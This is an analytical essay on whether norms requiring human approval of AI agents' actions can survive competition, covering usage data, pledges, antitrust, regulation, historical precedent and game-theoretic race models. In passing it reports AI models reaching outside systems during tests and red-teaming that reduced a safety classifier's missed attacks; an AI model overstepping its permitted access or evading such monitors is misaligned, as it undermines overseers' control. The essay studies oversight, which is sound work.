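Many users had moved away from manual approval while it was still the default. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have partly replaced advance approval with watching and stepping in, which would still satisfy a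 norm that a person must be able to stop the agent.

The same study has rougher data on agents that other companies build on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions Anthropic sampled, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Claude made these judgements from single actions. It could not see whether someone reviewed the work later, and it could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about purchasing.

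### How much safety does an approval prompt provide?

Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

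In this experiment, the testers rejected only six commands that auto mode had allowed. Adding their review to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of commands caught only slightly, from 937 (89%) to 943 (89.6%).

That result probably overstates how careless people are at work. The testers had no code or money of their own at risk, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. But its data on real use support the same conclusion. It graded sessions that its safety system had flagged, and 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so part of that difference may come from the kind of work they did.

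People do seem to pay attention when they are asked about something that matters. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. An approval rule like the wholesaler's, which covers only large payments and changes to the live shop, is much closer to approving a plan than to approving shell commands one by one. The poor results for permission prompts are therefore only weak evidence against it.

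The move to automated checks could, however, widen the safety gap between leaders and entrants. Any programmer can add a permission prompt, but a good classifier takes a lot of testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's classifier, and the resulting changes cut the share of synthetic attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. Running a classifier also uses extra tokens for every action. An entrant could have another open-weight model check its agent's actions, but an entrant that competes on price has a reason to leave the check out.

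### Which norms depend on the lag?

Terms of use, monitoring and bans depend most on leading developers staying ahead of open-weight models. After a comparable open-weight model comes out, hosts could restore some of these controls for a few months, but only if nearly all hosts cooperated or the licence required them to.

The lag matters less for product defaults than the argument about competition suggests, because many of the leaders' own customers already turn off approval prompts or never see them. A longer lag would mainly give buyers more time to come to expect the leaders' newer automated checks in every agent, and would not bring the prompts back. Trained habits fall somewhere in between in how much they depend on the lag, because buyers will probably keep the habits that make an agent more useful, whoever supplies the model.

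Once rules on deployers are in force, they don't depend on how long followers and open-weight models take to catch up. Until then, a wholesaler can have an employee approve payments whichever model it uses, but if it would rather not, it can already escape most of the pressure to do so.

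## How long does it take to establish a norm of human control?

A norm of human control is established if buyers keep following it once they can buy a comparable agent that doesn't require it. For the wholesaler, that means an employee still approves large payments when another firm offers an equally good agent that doesn't wait for approval. Leading developers made several safety pledges within days in September 2026, but they contain almost nothing about approving an agent's actions. Rules that bind users whichever supplier they choose have taken far longer, almost two years in the best-known scientific precedent and more than six for the EU's AI Act.

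Nobody can tell whether a norm has been established until the rival agent exists. The durations below therefore run from the first public step to the date a rule takes effect, and are minimums.

### Pledges take days but cover something else

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess finished models and the training process. Within days, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic was already working with such evaluators when Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. It therefore took the company less than 12 weeks to put the pledge into practice.

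This is human control over a developer, and it doesn't affect whether a customer's agent must ask before it pays for something. Evaluators could still help with an autonomy norm by checking before release whether a new model has kept a trained habit of asking, which outsiders can't easily do.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document with four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Its closest provision on agents is a promise that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).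 Business Standard's *US AI accord* connects the push for oversight to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached outside systems during tests. A purchasing agent could still spend a month's budget on the wrong stock, through an account it had permission to use, without breaking any promise in the accord.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December, more than nine weeks after signing, and set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If the companies keep to this schedule, the first controls will be in place three to four months after signing. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and no supervising agency.

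Its coverage of followers and open-weight models is also narrow. Amazon, which released the leading US open-weight model in December, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Meta signed, but it can't monitor copies of Muse Spark Open that run on other people's machines.

### Competition law makes a binding agreement slower

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI went further and agreed not to sell agents that make payments without human approval. Some buyers want such agents, so the agreement would remove a product that the three companies might otherwise compete to offer. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has a similar rule. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses from companies that break the US rule.

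Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition was unreasonable, which only Congress could decide. The developers' lawyers could reply that an approval step is a technical safety standard that doesn't restrict prices, and courts are often sympathetic to product standards. The agreement would not be clearly illegal, but the uncertainty would stop most companies from signing it quickly.

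The developers could reduce the antitrust risk by asking the US Department of Justice whether it would sue. An answer normally takes months but can come much faster when the government wants it to. In March 2020, the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised answers within seven days for joint projects against the pandemic. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a technical standard is normally acceptable if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent and nobody has to comply. The last condition protects competition, but it would defeat the purpose of this agreement, which is to stop members from offering an agent without the step.

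This suspicion is reasonable. In 1969, the US government sued the large carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. AI developers could likewise use a shared approval rule to avoid competing to develop something safer.

Each developer can avoid the competition law problem by adopting the rule on its own, but then it cannot be sure that the others will do the same. A law requiring the approval step would also avoid the problem, because the companies would have nothing to agree on. Trump's signature on the accord does not have that effect, so the signatories' regular meetings on standards remain subject to competition law.

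### Standards for agents

CAISI, the US testing body within the standards agency NIST, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative aims for people to adopt agents with confidence, and for agents to work securely for their users and with each other. NIST mostly leaves writing standards to industry. It hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps in existing standards, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*.

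The early work consisted of consultations, including one on the security of agents and one on how to identify them and record what they are allowed to do. Reliable identification would help with approval because a supplier's system could tell that an order came from software and check whether a person had authorised it. But a standard for recording authorisation doesn't require anyone to ask for it.

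Formal standards can be slow even when a law depends on them. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies to write the technical details for high-risk systems under the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission later cited the missing standards as a reason to postpone the Act's requirements for those systems.

A technical interface can spread much faster if it saves companies work. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, in November 2024, and OpenAI announced support for it four months later. The protocol's specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. A later version lets the maker of a tool label it as destructive, so that the scaffold can ask for approval before using it. But companies can adopt the protocol without following the recommendation,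 because a scaffold can use every tool the protocol offers without ever asking a person for approval, and the tool can't detect this.

### Law, and supervisors who already have powers

Article 14 of the AI Act is the most developed legal duty of human oversight. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, and interrupt or override it. The oversight measures must match the system's risk and autonomy. For most high-risk uses, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve individual actions. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

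The Commission proposed the article in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The wait from proposal to application is now at least six years and seven months. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years.

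US states can act faster, though their laws mostly cover developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about 12 months after it was introduced. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around their oversight, but it has no rule for a wholesaler's agent.

A federal law looks difficult to pass before 2029, when Trump's term ends. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the November 2026 elections. Even if all of them backed a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin sees better chances for narrow measures with support in both parties, possibly including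 "kill switches", and for provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A requirement that people can shut an agent down would be part of an autonomy norm, though less demanding than a requirement for prior approval.

Supervisors who already inspect an industry don't need a new law to set a norm of human control. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, issued a framework that its examiners can use to assess banks' AI agents. Under the framework, how strict the controls are depends on the consequences of a failure, not on how advanced the model is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore need closer human oversight than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative risk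 tiers, from uses under human control with no exposed customer or financial data to highly autonomous agents that can affect customers' money.

The framework also deals with people who approve without looking. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners can consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. The OCC followed a modest version of this itself when it wrote the framework with AI's help and had a person review, edit and approve the text.

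The OCC's framework gives banks no new legal duty, as National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) stresses. But a bank whose payment agent has no effective human oversight can expect questions at its next examination, whichever model the agent uses. Of the measures from autumn 2026, the framework probably comes closest to an autonomy norm that could survive the arrival of a rival agent, though it covers only one industry.

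### The recombinant-DNA pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy it. Some worried that bacteria carrying, for instance, genes from tumour viruses might escape a laboratory and infect people.

On 26 July 1974, the journal *Science* published a letter from Paul Berg and ten other scientists. They asked colleagues worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

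About 150 people, mostly biologists, held that meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments altogether. An NIH committee began turning this into detailed rules the day after the meeting ended, and the agency issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. The whole process took 23 months, including the seven-month pause.

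According to Berg's later account, researchers everywhere observed the pause. This was easier because few laboratories had the skills and materials for the work, and many of the researchers knew each other. Several signatories were leaders in the technique and gave up their own experiments. Scientists who waited could lose credit for a discovery, but hardly anyone was selling products based on the technique yet. Genentech, the first major company built on it, was not founded until April 1976.

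The NIH could then enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. Researchers had to describe their experiments to get them, so the agency also knew roughly who was doing what. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost NIH funding after he tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

Companies without NIH money could legally ignore the guidelines, so their behavior tested whether the norm was established. Congress debated extending the rules to them in 1977 and 1978 but passed no law. Most firms said they followed the guidelines anyway, which suggests a norm can survive the arrival of competitors who aren't legally bound by it. However, the NIH began to relax the rules substantially from 1979, as the feared accidents failed to happen, so the norm soon became easy to follow. An approval step for AI agents would stay easy to follow only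 if it covered few actions.

The group of leading AI developers is at least as small as the circle around Berg, but it has no common public funder. Private investors and customers pay for the models, and many of those customers would gain from removing the person who approves an agent's actions. Nobody has to describe an agent to a funding committee before switching it on. The greatest difference is probably in who can ignore the norm. In 1974, a newcomer needed a laboratory and rare skills, whereas a programmer with access to an open-weight model can delete an approval step in an afternoon. However, an approval step only requires a firm to wait, which is a smaller demand than Berg's request that his colleagues stop some of their work.

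### The durations compared

| Route | Start | Takes effect | Duration | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | 12 September 2026 | By 30 November 2026 | Under 12 weeks | Anthropic, by its own pledge |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 to 31 January 2027 (planned) | 3 to 4 months | Six signatories, voluntarily |
| Model Context Protocol | November 2024 | March 2025, with OpenAI's support | 4 months | Nobody, as regards human approval |
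| CAISI's agent standards | February 2026 | No binding date | 10 months so far | Nobody; standards are voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | Large developers |
| Recombinant-DNA guidelines | July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 months | Institutions with NIH funding |
| EU technical standards | May 2023 | Missed deadline of April 2025 | More than 2 years | Nobody directly; they support the AI Act |
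| AI Act, Article 14 | April 2021 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 6 years 7 months or 7 years 3 months | Providers of high-risk systems, whichever model they use |

Open-weight models lag by roughly five months. Only the first three routes took less time than that, and none of them lets anyone penalise a buyer who removes the approval step. The sample is small and mixes narrow measures with broad ones. A law covering only payments by agents could pass much faster than the AI Act did.

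### What keeps a norm in place after rivals arrive

A norm lasts longer if someone other than the developer would penalize the buyer for dropping it. Auditors already fill this role for payments. Many companies forbid whoever creates an order from also approving the payment, and auditors check that staff comply. An agent that does both breaks a rule much older than AI. The wholesaler's approval step may therefore need no new norm, only auditors who apply the old one to software. No equally widespread rule covers changes to a live web shop, although many software teams require a second person to review code.

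Contracts can spread the norm from strictly regulated industries to others. A bank that expects questions from its examiners can require its suppliers to keep a person in charge of certain actions, whatever model they use. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) advises banks to review their AI contracts in light of the OCC framework, but notes that this advice is the firm's and not the regulator's. A contract requirement for human control usually stays in force until the contract ends. A government could also set this requirement for its own suppliers.

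Liability works more slowly. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough by itself. Whether liability supports an autonomy norm depends mainly on whether a court would regard removing the approval step as careless. Courts can require more care than an industry usually takes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held that tugs without working radios were unseaworthy, though most tug owners didn't provide radios. But the ruling came four years after the storm that sank the barges. A wholesaler deciding today whether to keep its approval step has no comparable ruling on AI agents to guide it.

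Insurers can act before a court does. From about 2021, after a wave of ransomware attacks, many made a second login step a condition of cyber insurance. Most business policies run for a year, so a similar condition requiring human approval of agents' actions could reach insured firms within about 12 months after insurers adopt it. Insurers would first need enough claims to know that human approval reduces losses, and reported losses from purchasing agents may be too rare for that.

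A technical interface can enforce a norm if the other side of a transaction checks for compliance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed "mandates" to show what a user has authorised an agent to buy. If the wholesaler's suppliers accepted only orders with a signed mandate, removing the approval step from the scaffold would not be enough to let the agent order without approval, because it couldn't produce the signature. But the protocol also lets a user sign general limits in advance and be absent when the agent buys. To keep a person involved, suppliers would have to insist on a new signature for each large order, and they have little reason to turn away a customer whose payment is valid.

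### Does a norm carry over to the next model?

Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average. At that rate, a process as long as the one from Berg's letter to the NIH guidelines would span almost 14 releases, so a norm that had to start again with each model would never be established.

Whether a norm has to be set again for each new generation of models depends mostly on how it is written. A rule that a person must approve every payment above a certain amount applies to any model, but a rule that lets one tested model make payments alone is no use once the developer replaces that model. The OCC framework should carry over fairly well because it classifies uses by their consequences. Article 14 has already outlasted several generations of models. The Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and it can still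 apply to agents because it describes what a person must be able to do.

A well-written rule can lose its effect even if no one changes it. In *Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach describes how a tool meant only to support decisions can effectively start making them once employees routinely accept its recommendations. A provider's routine update can also change how a system behaves without triggering a new review. She proposes that company boards periodically check whether a system still does the job they approved. For the wholesaler, that could mean checking every few months how many orders the employee has actually rejected.

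Better models also weaken the case for requiring approval. If the old agent made a bad order every week and the new one makes one a year, the employee's approval will look like a waste of time, and the wholesaler may drop it without any pressure from a competitor. Anthropic replaced manual approval as the default in Claude Code partly because users approved nearly every prompt. The ability to watch and stop an agent is more likely to survive such improvements than approval of each step. Securities regulators already separate the two. Mondaq's *Spotlight On AI In Financial Services* sets out four levels of human involvement used by their international organisation, IOSCO. These include "human-in-the-loop", where the system acts only if a person approves, and "human-on-the-loop", where it acts unless a person objects.

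A new model gives developers another chance to set norms, but only for jobs that no earlier agent could do. If next year's agent can negotiate a two-year supply contract by itself, the wholesaler's rule on payments won't cover that job, which will need its own rule. Developers can also write some norms that apply anew to each model. For example, InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model before using that model in research to improve later ones.

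Extending an existing rule should usually be faster than creating the first one, because the institution and its procedures already exist. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk systems without a new law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. That is short enough to matter for a new kind of task, though the Commission also needs time to prepare the change. But it can add uses only in areas the Act already lists, such as employment and education, so it could not add the negotiation of a wholesaler's supply contracts this way.

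## Does a rival without the norm force the others to drop it?

A rival without the norm doesn't automatically force the others to drop it. The rival wins customers only if its unattended agent leaves them better off after they pay for its mistakes, and for many jobs it doesn't yet. But the leading developers may drop a norm because they expect such a rival, even before one arrives. Something like this happened in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development. That pledge was not an autonomy norm, though, and neither were the other cases of restraint that year.

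### One buyer and a $100 task

Suppose the wholesaler gives an agent a task that is worth $100 if it succeeds (all the figures in this example are invented). A leading developer charges $3 per task, and an employee spends $8 worth of time on review. Together they succeed 95% of the time. The employee catches the other 5% before they do any damage, so a failure costs the wholesaler only the value of the task. On average, the wholesaler nets

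0.95 × $100 − $8 − $3 = $84.

A follower sells an agent that costs $1 and works unattended. Nobody catches its failures, and each one does $40 of damage. If it succeeds 85% of the time, the wholesaler nets $85 − $1 − $6 = $78. It is better off with the reviewed agent, and the norm holds. If the follower's agent succeeds 92% of the time, the wholesaler nets $92 − $1 − $3.20 = $87.80, and the norm gives way. The break-even success rate p solves

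100p − 1 − 40(1 − p) = 84,

which gives p = 125/140, or about 89%.

The wholesaler would find it hard to tell whether an agent is above break-even. A trial of 100 tasks measures a success rate near 90% only to within about six percentage points. An agent that scores 92% could easily be below break-even, so a careful buyer would test it for longer before switching.

Once the follower's agent reaches 92%, the leader can't keep the customer by cutting its price, because the wholesaler would net only $87 even if the leader's agent were free. Cheaper review would work better. If the employee checked only the riskier orders, at a cost of $4 instead of $8, and the success rate stayed at 95%, the wholesaler would net $88. The leader could also drop the review requirement. If its agent succeeds 94% of the time unattended, the wholesaler nets $94 − $3 − $2.40 = $88.60.

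The last figure shows that the wholesaler may want to skip the review even without the follower. At a price of $3, the leader's own unattended agent breaks even at about 91%. The leader is months ahead, so its agent will probably reach 91% before the follower's reaches 89%. From then on the wholesaler would prefer to skip the review, and only the leader's norm prevents it. When the follower catches up, the wholesaler can skip the review by using the follower's agent.

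### How liability moves the break-even point

The $40 counts only if the wholesaler has to pay it. If each failure costs the buyer an amount L, the break-even success rate is

p = 1 − 15/(100 + L).

The 15 is what the wholesaler would gain by switching to a follower's agent that never failed, which would net $99 instead of $84.

| Cost of each failure to the buyer | Break-even success rate of the unattended agent |
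|---|---|
| $0 | 85% |
| $40 | 89% |
| $200 | 95% |
| $400 | 97% |
| $1,400 | 99% |

If the damage from a failure falls on a supplier who can't recover the loss, the wholesaler can ignore it and will switch to the follower once the follower's success rate reaches 85%. A law that made the wholesaler pay $400 for each failure would raise that threshold to 97%. The follower would then have to cut its failure rate from 8% to 3% to win the wholesaler's business.

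In principle, the law could make the follower pay instead. At a 92% success rate, the follower would add its expected cost of $3.20 to the $1 price, and the wholesaler would net the same $87.80 as before. This fails if the follower is a small entrant that couldn't pay a large claim, or if the wholesaler runs a downloaded model itself. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 disclaim liability, so the developer of the weights would probably pay nothing. For agents built on open-weight models, liability supports the norm more reliably if it falls on whoever deploys the agent.

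Insurance can undo the effect. If an insurer pays for the damage without asking how the agent works, L falls back towards zero, unless the insurer charges more for unattended agents.

### Why a small group can keep a rule

Whether the leading developers keep the norm depends on when buyers would find a rival attractive and on what the developers expect from each other.

Suppose n equal firms share a monthly profit π as long as all of them keep the approval step, so that each earns π/n. A defector takes the whole market for one month. The others then notice and drop the step too, and competition removes the profit for good. The discount factor δ measures how much firms care about the future. At δ = 0.99, a dollar next month is worth 99 cents today. Keeping the rule is worth

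(π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ)),

while defecting is worth π. Restraint is therefore stable if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, derives this condition for firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement. The same algebra applies to a rule that protects people. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, four need 0.75 and ten need 0.9. A larger group is harder to hold together because each member has a smaller share to lose and more to take from the others.

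Firms with a δ of 0.99 would pass this test easily, so impatience alone is unlikely to break up a group of four. The likelier cause is entry from outside. A defector's immediate gain doesn't change, as Ivaldi and colleagues explain, but it has less to fear from retaliation if an entrant is going to take the profit anyway. If entry ends the gains from restraint with probability q each month, the condition becomes

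δ(1 − q) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With four firms, the right-hand side is 0.75. If the firms expect entry in six months on average, q is 1/6 and the left-hand side is 0.99 × 5/6 = 0.825, so restraint is stable. If they expect it in three months, q is 1/3 and the left-hand side is 0.66, so each firm does better by defecting now, and the norm collapses even though no entrant has appeared. Restraint is stable only if the expected wait is longer than about 4.1 months.

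"Entry" here means that an outsider has taken the profit, so the wait for entry includes both the lag and the adoption delay. Slow buyers therefore help keep the group together.

### Which assumptions matter most?

In the model, a defector takes the whole market for one month, the others detect the defection after that month, and nothing is left to share once an entrant arrives. Changing any one of these assumptions changes how long the expected wait for an entrant must be for restraint to be stable.

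| Case (δ = 0.99) | Shortest expected wait for entry |
|---|---|
| Four firms, original assumptions | 4.1 months |
| Two firms | 2.0 months |
| Six firms | 6.3 months |
| Four firms, defection takes two months to detect | 8.0 months |
| Four firms, a defector wins only half of its rivals' customers | 2.5 months |
| Four firms, each keeps half its profit after the rule collapses | 7.5 months |

The speed of detection strongly affects how long a lead over outsiders a norm needs. The developers would notice a changed default in a rival's product within a day, because users would see it. They might take months to notice that a rival had trained its model to ask less often, so a norm about trained habits needs a longer lead than one about defaults.

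The last row may be the most realistic. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would still have profitable businesses if all of them dropped the approval step, so they have less to fear from each other's retaliation than members of a price cartel do. The step also may not raise their joint profit. A cartel's high prices do that directly, but an approval step makes agents slower and more expensive to use. The developers gain from it only if it prevents accidents that would otherwise bring lawsuits, stricter laws or a loss of trust. If it doesn't, they have no extra joint profit to protect, and the condition can't hold however far away the entrant is.

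Uncertainty about the date of entry also helps the norm survive. If all four firms knew that an entrant would take the market on 1 June, none would have a reason to keep to the norm in May. Each would then expect the others to drop it in May, so none would have a reason to keep to it in April either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so the norm would never hold. Real firms probably don't reason that far ahead, but a predictable release by a follower is still worse for the norm than an unpredictable one.

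Even if the condition holds, the firms may not cooperate. Ivaldi and colleagues note that theory is little help in predicting whether a given industry will settle on a cooperative or competitive outcome.

### Contestable markets

In the economic theory of contestable markets, the threat of entry constrains even a monopolist. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, calls a market perfectly contestable if newcomers can match the incumbent's methods and perceived quality, and can leave without losing what they invested. Profits above the normal rate or unnecessary costs then attract "hit-and-run" entry, in which a newcomer undercuts the incumbent, collects the gains and leaves when conditions turn against it.

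Whether an approval step is an unnecessary cost depends on who benefits from it. In the $100 task, the $8 review is worth the money to the wholesaler as long as the alternative is an 85% agent. If the review mostly protects the wholesaler's suppliers or the public, the wholesaler sees it as waste, and a contestable market would remove it as it would an inefficient factory.

The market for routine agents is fairly contestable. An entrant can download a model, rent servers by the month and stop renting if the business fails. Nobody can yet enter the market for jobs that only the newest closed models can do. Entrants also lack the leaders' reputation and more polished scaffolds, so buyers may not see them as equals even when the underlying model is as good. Baumol warns that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable.

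His theory also assumes that entrants can judge their prospects by the prices incumbents charge before they enter. That assumption is doubtful here, because a leader can switch off an approval step as fast as a competitor can advertise not having one. An entrant whose only selling point was having no approval step would then lose its advantage, and that prospect might deter it from entering. But most entrants can also offer lower prices, so this deterrent is probably weak.

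### What do models of AI races add?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. The model has no repeated sales and no retaliation. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. An "enmity" parameter e measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

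If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the importance of capability relative to safety, e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and four each choose 0.25, so going from two teams to four raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. Halving the enmity among four teams lowers the risk to 50% again.

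If capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. The second team could win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it accepts second place, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and doubling the lead allows 0.8. This supports the idea that a longer lead allows more caution, but the relevant lead is the one over the nearest rival, which among the top developers has typically lasted only weeks.

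More information makes this race more dangerous. With four teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, publishing every team's capabilities raises the risk from 75% to 80%. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* shows that the effect depends on what teams learn, since they may compete less if they find they are far apart and cut corners if they find they are close.

Whether rivals stop racing can depend on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop advancing a dangerous technology but can't restart. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, provided that continuing eventually becomes riskier than it is worth. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop. If a firm thinks its rival is likely to be the type that never stops, both race until disaster. When the firms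 have intermediate trust in each other, faster detection can backfire because it makes waiting for the other to stop first more attractive.

Two newer papers disagree about whether fear of a shared catastrophe is enough to restrain competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the advantage of coming first keeps rivals racing however large the catastrophe would be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. In their model, two firms earn profits continuously and can respond to each other's progress, and disaster becomes possible only when capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate.

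The second setting is closer to the market for purchasing agents, which has no finish line. But in that model, two firms level with the safety threshold gain from pacing themselves only if the disaster rate from racing is at least

(1 − g)(α − β),

where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow if both race. If profits would grow at 30% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the threshold is 0.15, or about a 14% chance each year of losing the whole business. A developer faces nothing like that risk from its customers' bad stock orders. Fear of a common disaster might restrain the most dangerous uses of agents, but it won't preserve an approval step on everyday purchases.

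Smaller failures mostly hurt the firm that skips the precaution, or its customers. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which the risk falls on the developer that skips precautions, while safe developers spend more and move more slowly. An approval step also costs money and slows a firm down. Liability makes the race for agents more like the one in the model, because a firm that skips the step has to pay for the failures that result.

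### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The requirement did not depend on what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed it.

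The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an Anthropic executive saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, relayed by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

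Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the feared situation "has not yet arisen", but it removed the commitment because it considered the situation likely enough to prepare for. This resembles the group model, where the prospect of a less restrained rival is enough to end restraint before any customer has left. An important difference is that no other developer had promised to match Anthropic's pledge.

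A less flattering explanation is that Anthropic would never have kept the pledge once it became expensive, and competition only led it to admit this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi endorses another commentator's view that Anthropic had "stopped pretending" to have red lines at which it would pause unilaterally. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic had never reached the point at which the pledge required a pause.

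Competition didn't weaken everything in the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* finds that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' protections if they are more effective and cost about the same, so a stricter rival could now make Anthropic stricter. Some other commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. The firms in the group model behave this way, and such a commitment could last in a group whose members can check on each other. But Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, and the changelog of its later *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more versions by 8 July.

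### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

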